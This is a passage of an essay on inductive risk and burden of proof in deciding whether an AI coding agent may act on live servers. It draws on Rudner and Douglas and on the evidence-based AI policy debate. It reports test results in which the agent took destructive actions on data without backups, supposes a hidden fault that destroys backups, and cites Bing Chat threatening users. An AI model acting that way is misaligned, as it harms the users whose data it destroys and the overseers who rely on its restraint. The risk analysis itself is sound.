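The owner can use the same evidence to justify adding backups and to refuse the agent access to live data, because a mistake would do much more harm in one case than in the other. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this judgement should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

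Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. For example, a forecaster could tell the owner that the probability of a destructive action is 8% without saying whether that is acceptable. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the figure is right, which also takes a judgement about the evidence.

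Heather Douglas later showed that such judgements begin before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, experts who examined the same slides of rats' livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Researchers face the same difficulty when they score an AI system's borderline answers. Douglas thinks the harm a mistake would cause can affect how much evidence people demand, but must not count as evidence itself. For instance, the harm from losing a database doesn't make an agent any more likely to delete it.

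A simple calculation shows how much the cost can matter. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 1 if it goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it fails, and let p be the probability of failure. Releasing the system is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000

which means that p must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The owner could apply this to each task. Suppose a completed task is worth 1, and a destructive action on live data without a backup counts as a loss of 1,000. The agent took such actions in 12% of test tasks without a backup. Even if the rate on live data were half that, it would be about 60 times the break-even rate of roughly 0.1%. Letting the agent do those tasks unsupervised would therefore not be sensible under any of the six standards.

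When there is a backup, the loss from a destructive action might be only 10, for the time needed to restore the data. The limit on p is then 1/11, or about 9%. The tested rate is 2%, so the agent would still be worth using if live data made it four times as likely to take destructive action. The owner could approve these tasks with only a rough idea of how live data affect the agent, as long as the backups are reliable and out of its reach.

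More evidence is valuable when it could change the decision. Suppose the owner sees a 0.5% chance that the agent has a hidden fault that would eventually destroy the backups too. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 1,000 for the whole release, going ahead would lose about 4 on average. A trial that catches 90% of faulty agents and passes every sound one would reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.05% among those that pass. Running the trial and releasing only an agent that passes would be worth

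0.995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.495

before subtracting the cost of the trial. The owner should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.495 for it.

Storing extra copies of the data where the agent can't reach them might reduce the loss from 1,000 to 100. Releasing the agent without a trial would then also be worth 0.495 on average, even though the owner had learned nothing new about it. This is a strong argument for Konrad and colleagues' approach, since a safeguard can sometimes substitute for better evidence, but the safeguard only helps if it still works when the agent fails.

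### Who has to prove what

These calculations need a probability, and people often can't agree on one for a new system. Who has the burden of proof can then settle the decision. Suppose everyone agrees that the coding agent's rate on live servers must be below 10%, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 4% to 24%. The agent stays off the servers if the owner has to prove that the rate is below 10%, but goes live if a critic has to prove that it is above 10%.

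Governments face the same problem with AI regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues likewise ask for strong evidence of a risk before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. Inductive risk partly supports this view, because unnecessary restrictions can also harm people by keeping useful systems from them.

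In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding strong evidence can prevent people from ever getting it. Companies choose what to disclose about their own systems. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and harms that haven't happened yet leave no record.

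The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence that the next flight would be safe. If the flights were independent and equally risky, a failure rate as high as 28% would still have been consistent with that record at the 95% confidence level.

Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They note that the paper by Bommasani and colleagues didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. That is a good reason to examine the paper's argument carefully, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

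Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would produce more evidence.

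They are probably too quick to dismiss the burden of process rules, since independent risk assessments take more than extra paperwork. But this burden is usually much lighter than that of a ban, and Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for highly committal policy. Both sides could therefore support many reporting requirements. Gupta and colleagues also think preliminary evidence can justify monitoring and incident reporting, as long as nobody presents it as settled.

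The coding agent's owner should have to show that it is safe enough for live servers. The owner has the test results and can pay for a trial, while the customers have no test results, can't pay for a trial, and would lose their data if the forecast was wrong. Keeping the agent off the servers for another month would have drawbacks, but the owner could reverse that decision at any time. An engineer who wants the agent to get approval before every destructive command shouldn't have to prove that the rate is 24%, because the 36 destructive actions in 300 test tasks without a backup are enough to justify the requirement.
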